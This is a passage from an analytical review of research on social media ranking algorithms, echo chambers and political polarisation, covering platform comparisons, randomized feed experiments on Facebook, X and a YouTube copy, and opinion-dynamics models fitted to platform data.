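In *The echo chamber effect on social media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021) compared users' political leanings with the average leaning of their neighbours on four platforms. On Facebook and Twitter, the two were strongly correlated, and users formed clusters on both sides of an issue. Reddit and Gab each had a single community, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab, a lightly moderated platform similar to Twitter.

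Cinelli and colleagues distinguish platforms where users can adjust the feed, such as Reddit, from those where they can't, such as Facebook and Twitter. This distinction would fit the idea that ranking separates people. But the researchers acknowledge that Reddit and Gab might each be a single echo chamber, and a community that mostly agrees is closer to consensus than to segregation.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of ties. A tie meant following someone on Twitter, replying to someone on Reddit, and commenting on the same post on Facebook. People reply to opponents to argue, whereas people who comment on a page's posts often like that page, which makes them look similar even if they never interact. A separate comparison of news on Facebook and Reddit removed the difference in topic and still found more segregation on Facebook, but it kept the difference in ties. Cinelli and colleagues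 also analysed Reddit one forum at a time, so they couldn't detect users sorting themselves between forums. Their results therefore don't show that an adjustable feed reduces segregation.

Even on Twitter, few users may belong to a closed group under a strict definition. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2024), in *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, found that only about 0.35% of users in the Italian debate about Covid-19 vaccines were in echo chambers, but those users accounted for nearly a third of the retweets. Estimates of segregation on the same platform can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count users or posts.

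### Contact across party lines on X and TikTok

Research on Twitter still finds contact across party lines. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) found that Democrats interacted with the other party slightly more often than Republicans did, but were more negative in those interactions than in ones with their own party. Contact that keeps ρ above zero may therefore do little to change minds.

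According to *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026), 32% of replies by Republican legislators went to users on the other side, compared with 5.6% of replies by Democratic legislators. Democrats accounted for about 73% of all interactions in the data. If they also wrote 73% of the replies, about 13% of all replies went to the other side. That is closer to full segregation than Facebook friendships are, though politicians are not typical users.

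Researchers have used test accounts to study recommendations on TikTok, where they matter more than friendships. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and about 7.5% fewer from the other side. Both kinds of account still received some videos from the other side. Like the tilt on X, this imbalance leads towards consensus in the voter model.

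The order of comments can also vary between viewers. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) examined 14 videos on which TikTok strongly personalised that order. Right-leaning comments ranked higher for conservative accounts on some videos, but the ranking of left-leaning comments didn't consistently match the viewer's politics. With 14 videos and 17 partisan accounts, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that personalisation doesn't always sort comments by ideology.

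### When users move to another platform

If people leave a platform because they dislike its politics, segregation can increase without showing up in measurements of that platform. Suppose F, G, H, I and J leave the ten-person network together and join another platform. The three ties between the camps disappear, and each platform is left with five people who agree. A researcher who studied only one platform would find consensus, even though the ten people would be fully segregated. This resembles Schelling's model, in which people move but never change type.

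*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines ideological segregation in the news links that users posted around the 2020 and 2024 American elections. It rates each user by the political leaning of the outlets that user linked to. By 2024, Bluesky's users were strongly left-leaning and Truth Social's were mostly on the far right. Content on Bluesky was still not uniform, since about 7% of the rated links there led to outlets right of centre.

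Between 2020 and 2024, X lost left-leaning users and gained right-leaning ones. When Di Martino and colleagues combined 2024 data from X and Bluesky, the range of opinions looked much like Twitter's in 2020. The news sources that received the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 were also more similar to those on Bluesky in 2024 (a score of 0.61, where 1 means identical proportions) than to those on X (0.48). Some of Twitter's left-leaning users seem to have moved to Bluesky.

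From 2020 to 2024, X's users became more evenly split between left and right, because the platform started with a left-leaning majority. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) suggests, however, that X may be becoming a place where users mostly agree, like Bluesky and Truth Social. Both descriptions could be right, since a platform that moves from a left-leaning majority to a right-leaning one passes through an even split.

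YouTube had the most even spread of opinion in 2024. But this measurement used links from video descriptions, so it describes the channels that upload videos and may not describe their viewers.

Twitter users who were active in both elections seldom changed sides. Of these 6,786 users, 96% of those on the left and 87% of those on the right stayed on the same side. Di Martino and colleagues expected 91% on the left and 88% on the right from random variation in the links people post. Some of the apparent changes may be measurement error, so the true rate at which people change their minds could be even lower.

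The reasons people give for switching platforms often have little to do with ranking. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) attributes the move to Bluesky to ownership and moderation changes elsewhere. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) describes how bans also push users towards less regulated platforms. A platform could therefore still lose one of its ideological groups even if it stopped ranking for engagement.

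This kind of sorting is the closest that recent measurements come to the separate components in the models, but there is a large gap in the evidence because Di Martino and colleagues didn't track individuals from one platform to another. They also acknowledge that their data can't establish why platforms changed. Someone who posts on both X and Bluesky can carry opinions between them, so researchers would need to measure how many users the platforms share, and what those users see on each, to know whether the platforms are separate.

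### People who see little politics

Most of these measurements cover political news, which is a small part of what people see. In the 2014 data, only about 13% of links concerned subjects such as politics, national news or world affairs. *What's Not to Like?* (Praet, Guess and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users' page likes were polarised for political subjects but mostly not for sports, food or music. People who vote differently can therefore see each other's posts in a football group, and those posts count as crossing between camps even if they are unlikely to change anyone's vote.

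Averages also tend to leave out users with no clear political leaning. In the data Braghieri and colleagues used, people whom Facebook had assigned no political leaning made up 28% of news views but only 13% of shares. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* that these users' clicks closely resembled those of centrists. Comparing committed liberals with committed conservatives therefore exaggerates how divided the average user's feed is.

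### Contact outside the platform

Facebook friendships often begin at school, at work or in the family, as Bakshy and colleagues point out, so many cross-party friendships would survive if the feed hid the friends' posts or the users left Facebook. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) describes a method that matches voters to their Twitter accounts and compares the share of their own party among the accounts they follow with the share among their neighbours. But people may never talk politics with their neighbours, so living near someone is weaker evidence of influence than being their friend.

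In a spin model, even a few offline ties matter. Two camps with no contact online can still influence each other at one family dinner, so full segregation on a platform wouldn't guarantee that opinions stop changing.

### News sources as a stand-in for opinions

Studies that infer people's politics from their links to news outlets assume that everything an outlet publishes has the same slant. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* (2025) discusses research by Green and colleagues on the *Wall Street Journal*, which looks centrist on average. They found that some of its stories circulated only on the right, others only on the left, and very few were centrist.

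Outlet-level averages understate how much Democrats and Republicans differ in what they read. When Braghieri and colleagues gave every article its outlet's average slant, the gap in slant between the articles Democrats and Republicans clicked on fell from 0.16 to 0.10. The understatement is larger on social media than elsewhere. Democrats and Republicans who started at the same outlet's homepage read articles with almost the same slant.

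Errors can also make users look less segregated than they are. Someone who links to an article to mock it may look like a supporter, so a divided group of users could seem to share the same news.

### Is segregation still growing?

A single measurement can't show whether segregation is stable or still increasing toward a complete split. In the voter model with rewiring, noise can hold ρ at 0.20 indefinitely, but a population without noise could pass through 0.20 on its way to full segregation. Facebook's friendship data from 2014 are consistent with either possibility.

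Repeated measurements have not shown a steady trend. Fraxanet and colleagues tracked the difference between the outlets that liberals and conservatives clicked on from 2017 to 2020. The difference shrank gradually for most of that time, then grew sharply in 2020 as conservatives turned to more extreme outlets. The increase roughly coincided with a change to Facebook's ranking, but a pandemic and a presidential election also occurred in 2020, and the effects of the three events can't be separated in these data.

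These figures describe clicks, which can change within weeks, while friendships may take years to change. Facebook's feed has also changed since then. González-Bailón and Lazer note that the feed now includes posts chosen entirely by the algorithm, so measurements based on what friends, pages and groups post no longer cover everything it can show.

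## What happened when researchers changed people's feeds?

When researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen users, the posts those users saw usually changed much more than their opinions did. The clearest exception is a trial on X, where turning on the ranking algorithm made people's views on policy and current news slightly more conservative. No trial split its participants into separate camps, but none could have, because each changed relatively few people's feeds for about three months at most.

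Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several trials around the 2020 American election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

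A second trial came closer to the feeds in the models, which favour agreement. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For a random half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics.

| Source of the posts shown | Usual feed | Changed feed |
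|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Excluding sources in the middle, the share of posts from the other side rose from 28% to 44%. With two equal camps, random mixing would give 50%, so the change removed most of the segregation in what these people saw. Yet Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

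The treatment may have added only about one political post a day from the other side. Based on the study's averages, participants went from seeing about 55 posts of any kind a day from the other side to about 71, but only about 7% of the posts the median Facebook user saw were political.

The result doesn't help much in choosing between the reinforcement and rejection models that Keijzer and Mäs compared. Participants should have become less extreme under reinforcement and more extreme under rejection. Neither happened, although the two effects could have cancelled out.

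Participants became more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to react to each post from the other side. Both changes would lead a feed that learns from engagement to bring the like-minded posts back.

Turning off the whole platform had somewhat larger effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which people deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. Affective polarisation fell slightly and voting choices shifted by an estimated 2.6%, but the voting shift was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

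### Was the comparison feed a normal one?

During the trial by Guess and colleagues, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published paper didn't mention them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these changes had altered the ranked feed that the trial compared with the chronological one.

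Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. If a drop of that size had lasted the whole trial, the ranked feed without the changes would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November and covered just over half of the trial. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently.

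*Science*, which had published the trial, printed the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers, and that the journal's editor, Holden Thorp, thought no correction was warranted. The original authors responded in their own letter, according to Courthouse News. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might have differed under another ranking system.

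Bagchi and colleagues make a good case about misinformation. Their case about polarisation is weaker, because they measured which news people saw, not what people thought. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed milder than usual, the trial could have missed an effect of the normal algorithm, but their data don't show that there was such an effect. This criticism applies less to the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of its groups had a ranked feed and the changes presumably affected both.

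Another trial based on the 2020 feeds appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and removing those sources didn't measurably change users' beliefs. The article, by a misinformation researcher, criticises the trial's control group and warns that platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

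### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta trials took something away from long-time users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so the researchers could run the trial without X's cooperation by paying people to use one or the other.

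The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. Before it began, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

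This design contains two experiments. One tests the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the other tests the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. In the attitude rows, positive numbers mean a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
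|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching the other way are. About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

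A small sample can't explain the null result for switching off, because that group was three times as large as the one that switched on. The difference between the two results is also unlikely to be chance. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined attitudes would have moved by −0.12 rather than +0.02. That 0.14 gap is nearly three times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

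Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. This is a little surprising, because readers in the study by Milli and colleagues said that the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking made them feel worse about the other side. A reaction to ten tweets may not last, or it may not change how people see the other party.

### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. Much of the difference came from people following conservative political activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

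These follows also change the chronological feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the trial. For people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, conservative accounts supplied nine percentage points more of the posts than for those who had not, an increase of 60%. Turning the algorithm off would therefore have removed only part of its effect on what they saw. The same may already have been true of the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, because they may have followed such accounts before the trial.

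This persistence resembles what rewiring does in the models, because the new ties keep carrying posts after the ranking changes.

Rewiring replaces old ties with new ones, but users in this trial seem to have only added ties, since they were no less likely to follow liberal accounts after the switch. As in the ten-person network, new ties alone can reduce the share that cross between camps but can't bring it to zero. Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of followed accounts only once, at the end, so they could not observe unfollowing directly. The average effect on follows also doesn't show whether more of the new ties were between camps or within them, because it doesn't separate Democrats who followed conservative activists from Republicans who did.

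The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred the persistence from two different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could make these users react differently.

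### A shift in one direction

Users' average opinion moved in one direction, as it would under a common field in an Ising-type model. If the algorithm were splitting users into camps, we would instead expect Democrats to become more liberal and Republicans more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more likely.

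For Democrats, the algorithm even made the feed less segregated. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. (Posts by political activists were an exception, because the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side more strongly in both groups.)

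But the comparison with a common field isn't perfect. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in attitudes, while Democrats' views hardly moved, even though their mix of political posts changed more. In the Ising model, a weak common field moves people by about the same amount if their leanings are equally strong, whichever side they lean toward. The pattern on X looks more like a common push combined with a rule from Axelrod's model or the bounded confidence models, in which people ignore views too far from their own. That combination could widen the distance between the parties a little, because only one side moves. This reading is tentative because Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably.

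The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people most, which happened to be conservative content. In another country, the same kind of ranking could favour the other side.

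### Moving hostile posts up or down

Affective polarisation did change in a trial that targeted hostile posts directly. Researchers usually need a platform's help to run real-world experiments and rarely get it, as Tucker and Allen point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran the trial without X's help, using a browser extension that reordered the "For You" feed as it loaded. They described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025.

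A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the trial. They saw an unchanged feed for three days, and then the extension ran for seven days. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

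Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those shown more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to the change in American attitudes over about three years. The effects are uncertain, since the plausible range for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the trial ended, so it can't show how long the effects lasted.

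The amount of hostile content probably explains much of the contrast with Facebook. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Affective polarisation may therefore depend less on who posts than on how hostile the posts are. That would be a problem for spin models, in which a post carries only its author's opinion.

The trial also doesn't settle whether opponents' hostile posts attract readers, repel them or leave them unmoved, because the posts it added came from the reader's own side. Those posts made people colder without any contact with an opponent. Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier field experiments showed people more content from the other party, and that one found less polarisation while another found more.

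Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts. Among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much use or engagement, although a larger trial could still find a small loss.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

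For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, people watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four suggestions. Some people got three suggestions that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while others got an even balance. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one picked at random.

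The slanted suggestions raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives, but attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted suggestions moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction.

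These experiments also give a rare measure of how strongly people prefer their own side when offered both. Liberals and conservatives picked videos that supported their view only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random. Many models use a much stronger preference. However, people may have had trouble telling a video's politics from its thumbnail, especially for liberal videos on gun control.

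The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and both kinds of sequence had about the same effect on their views. In the real recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects. The experiments also didn't use each person's viewing history to recommend videos, so they left out the feedback loop.

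### One person's feed or everyone's

A trial that changes a few people's feeds measures how those people respond while everyone around them stays the same. If a platform changes its ranking for everyone, each user's friends change too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the control substations they left alone. In both tests, the engineers would find no difference between the two groups, even though raising demand can cause a blackout.

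The mean-field Ising model gives an idea of how large the gap could be. Suppose opinion is evenly split and a new ranking gives users a weak push towards +1, with βH = 0.02. Average opinion when everyone gets the push is the solution of

m = tanh(βJzm + βH).

In a small trial, m stays at zero for everyone else, so the participants' average is tanh(0.02) whatever the strength of social influence.

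| Social influence (βJz) | Rise in the share holding +1, small trial | Rise when everyone's feed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 0.95 | 1 point | 13 points |

Enrolling more people doesn't solve the problem. If half of all users get the push at βJz = 0.8, the share holding +1 rises by about 3 points among them and 2 points among the rest, so the measured difference is still one point.

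Experiments can miss effects on ties in the same way. In the voter model with rewiring, a network with four friends per person splits once φ passes about 0.38. Suppose a new feature raised φ from 0.3 to 0.5. If everyone had the feature, the network would split in two. If 1% of users had it, the average φ would be 0.302 and the network would presumably stay connected, so the researchers would find just that some participants had dropped a few more friends.

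The effect a trial finds on individuals can even be the opposite of the effect on the whole population. In the model by De Marzo and colleagues, weak personalisation makes each person more likely to keep their usual opinion, yet it can bring the population to consensus sooner.

Real trials also can't fully isolate their participants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone with a chronological feed still sees what friends found through the algorithm and shared. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign whole groups of connected people to the same feed, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had done so.

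They go too far, I would say, only if one takes them to mean that individual trials reveal nothing about a platform.

 

In the mean-field model, social influence multiplies a feed's direct effect on individuals, so if the direct effect is zero, the collective effect is also zero. Null results therefore limit how large the collective effect can be, but only loosely. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects above 0.12 standard deviations, and if social influence amplified an effect of that size fivefold, the collective effect would be 0.6 standard deviations.

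### Processes slower than a trial

The trials lasted between 23 minutes and three months, but some processes in the models take years. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, for example, users' histories can take about four years to diverge, so a three-month trial would cover about 6% of that time.

Taking a feed away for a few weeks doesn't reveal what it did over several years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to having long-time users of the language app Duolingo stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. The same problem arises in the models with changing ties. Once a network has split into separate camps, a chronological feed shows people only posts from the friends they have left. A trial that switched off the ranking at that point would find no effect, just as it would on a platform where ranking had never mattered.

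Experiments that switch an algorithm on, like Gauthier and colleagues', partly avoid this problem. But the ranked feed is the default on X, so many of their participants had probably used it before they chose the chronological one. A better test would start with people new to a platform, as Nyhan and colleagues suggest. In their own study, the effects of the treatment didn't vary with how long people had been on Facebook, which is weak evidence against a slow build-up.

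People who write posts also adapt over time. Frimer and others, cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, measured a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. A trial that reorders posts for a few thousand readers does not change those incentives, so both the treatment and control groups read posts that years of ranking may already have shaped.

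## Can the models be fitted to data from platforms?

Researchers have fitted opinion models to data from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, Gab and the Russian network VKontakte, but none of these fits settles whether users are heading for consensus, a lasting mix or a full split. Most of the fits use data from a single moment, when quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of opinions and ties. There is better evidence on how people respond to opposing views, because experiments can test that directly.

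### Three things to measure

Keijzer and Mäs argue that the effect of personalisation depends on how people respond to what they read (the individual level), who receives each message (the local level), and the shape of the whole network (the global level).

At the individual level, personalisation raises polarisation in the reinforcement model but lowers it in the rejection model. With personalisation, the most extreme users in the rejection model meet only people slightly less extreme than themselves, who gradually draw them back.

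A simplified calculation shows why the two rules give different results. Suppose two camps of equal size hold opinions of 0.6 and −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Under reinforcement, a post from the reader's own camp moves the reader's opinion 0.1 away from zero, and a post from the other camp moves it 0.1 towards zero. Under rejection, a post from the reader's own camp has no effect because its members already agree, and a post from the other camp moves the reader's opinion 0.1 away from zero.

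| Posts from the reader's own side | Average move per post, reinforcement | Average move per post, rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no personalisation) | 0 | 0.05 outwards |
| 90% | 0.08 outwards | 0.01 outwards |

At the local level, Keijzer and Mäs revisited the version of Axelrod's model with one-to-many messages. Stronger homophily increased the extra fragmentation these messages cause, until there was little room for more groups to form.

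Their global example uses a bounded confidence model with 120 people and ten ties each. They represented stronger personalisation by lowering the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, one very large opinion group usually formed alongside some small ones. At 0.2, the largest group was considerably smaller and several groups were closer in size. Networks where friends had many friends in common broke into more groups, especially when personalisation was strong. Researchers know the full structure of very few online networks, and even less about how much different platforms' networks overlap.

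### Do people move towards opposing views?

In most experiments, people move slightly towards opposing arguments or hardly move at all. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave people arguments against their political views. On average, their attitudes moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards those arguments. Personalised messages and interactive chats worked no better than a single generic message.

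*Unnecessarily divided* (2026) found that civil conversations between people who disagree reduce polarisation more than people expect. People avoid such conversations partly because their expectations are low.

People with strong views seem to change them less. ISSEP's *Facts Won't Save Us* reports a 2025 experiment in Poland by Kossowska and colleagues, who challenged participants' beliefs directly. Participants near the political centre changed their beliefs more than those towards either end. An Ising-type model could represent this by giving committed people stronger personal fields, whereas in the basic voter model everyone is equally easy to convert.

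In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) tested the competing influence rules in a social media setting. They found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when people disagreed very strongly. In a simulation using their estimates, reducing personalisation lowered polarisation. This is probably the most direct answer so far to the question Keijzer and Mäs left open in 2022, and it supports the view that personalised feeds add to polarisation.

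Older experiments mostly found that repulsion is rare. In *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022), Casas and colleagues gave liberals an incentive to read sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives an incentive to read sites such as Mother Jones. They found little evidence that either group moved away from the views it read. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for the same reaction in three survey experiments and, according to PoliSciData, found no significant backlash, even among people with strong initial attitudes.

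*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) reuses data from experiments in which Takács, Flache and Mäs tried to provoke repulsion among students at the University of Groningen. In the first, 108 students rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100, saw an answer supposedly from another participant, and rated the statements again. In the second, real pairs exchanged opinions through chat software. In some rounds the researchers encouraged dislike by telling partners that they studied different subjects, having them play a game in which each could betray the other, and letting them send a stigmatising message. In their 2016 paper, the researchers report that neither disagreement nor dislike pushed opinions apart.

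The main exception is a 2018 field experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which people saw opposing views from a Twitter bot for a month. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) shows how a whole population could react this way. In its model, wider exposure reduces fragmentation when people are drawn towards each other's views but raises polarisation when repulsion dominates.

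People could move towards their opponents without becoming more extreme among friends, so evidence against rejection doesn't count as support for reinforcement. Keijzer and Mäs cite ample evidence for reinforcement, but much of it comes from offline discussions, and posts may be too short to convey the arguments involved. The Facebook trial that reduced like-minded posts found no effect on extremity.

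Most of these experiments also used arguments, news articles or polite conversation, so they provide little evidence about hostile posts from opponents, which an engagement-ranked feed may favour.

### Rates of opinion change on VKontakte

Kozitsin (2022), in *Linking theory and empirics*, estimated an influence rule from data on about 1.6 million VKontakte users. The data give each user's estimated support for the Russian government on three dates in 2018, based on the information sources they subscribed to. Kozitsin divided users into opponents and supporters and counted how many changed sides between February and July.

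| User in February | Friends on average on the same side | Friends on average on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 2.5% switched | 4.8% switched |
| Supporter | 4.9% switched | 6.6% switched |

Users on VKontakte whose friends disagree with them switch opinion only about two percentage points more often than users whose friends agree. In a voter model without noise, a user who copies a friend always switches if the friend disagrees and never switches otherwise. Most of the switching on VKontakte therefore counts as noise in the model, although some of it may be error in the estimated opinions. With these switching rates, the mean-field equation has a single stable state, in which 64% of users are opponents and 36% are supporters, so neither opinion takes over.

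The simulated users were less sorted than the real ones. Kozitsin measured sorting with a coefficient that is 0 under random mixing and 1 when no friendships cross between the sides. It was 0.109 on VKontakte and never rose above 0.05 in the model. If both sides have about the same number of friends per person, 0.109 means that roughly 44% of friendships cross between them, compared with 49% under random mixing. VKontakte friendships were much closer to random than Facebook friendships, perhaps partly because most VKontakte users were near the middle of the scale, where the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary.

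To make the model more realistic, Kozitsin added a middle opinion, let people replace ties to those who disagreed with them, and let the feed block some contact between them. With φ = 0.2 and a 10% chance of blocking, the model roughly matched the share of each opinion, the homophily and the polarisation at the same moment. The network did not split at any setting Kozitsin tried.

The value φ = 0.2 isn't directly comparable with φ in the voter model, because people who keep a tie here usually keep their opinion too. Of every 100 contacts between people who disagree, about 20 end in a replaced tie and only about 5 in a changed opinion, so replaced ties make up about 80% of these changes. That might be enough to split a network without noise, but between 3% and 6% of contacts between people who agree also change someone's opinion, which keeps creating new disagreements.

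Kozitsin chose φ to make the model fit and did not count dropped ties. The friendship data come from a single date, so they can't show who dropped whom. In the two-opinion version, an error of two percentage points in some of the estimated rates could also explain the missing homophily without any rewiring, at least on networks with many mutual friends.

The model's short-term trends resembled those in the data, but the rates were estimated from the same snapshots, so the match doesn't show that the model can predict new data. When Kozitsin estimated the rates again from the second and third snapshots, the long-run share of opponents in the three-opinion model rose from 31% to 34%. Kozitsin concluded that only short-term predictions are meaningful, because the rates probably change over time.

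### Matching patterns on other platforms

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, compared a reinforcement model with Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion. A person's opinion x changes at the rate

−x + K × Σ tanh(α × contact's opinion),

where the sum runs over current contacts. K is the strength of social influence and α is how controversial the topic is. People tend to contact others with similar opinions, and a homophily exponent sets how strongly.

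The model reproduced two patterns. The most active users held the most extreme opinions, and users' opinions resembled those of the accounts they followed. But the match was qualitative, and Baumann and colleagues set the homophily exponent to 1 for the first pattern and 2 for the second. They took only the share of mutual ties from the data. The exponent also combines the effects of users' own choices and the platform's algorithm, so even an exact estimate wouldn't isolate the effect of the feed.

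The opposed camps in this model are also temporary. With moderate homophily, everyone eventually moves to one side, although the time this takes grows at least exponentially as homophily increases. The model can therefore fit data from a divided debate well and still predict later consensus.

In *The drivers of online polarization*, Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022) ran 900 combinations of settings and quantitatively compared the resulting opinions of users and their neighbours with those that Cinelli and colleagues had measured on Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. Three of the settings represent the feed. The first sets the range of opinions a user can see, the second shifts that range towards the extremes, and the third strengthens ties inside the range and weakens those outside it.

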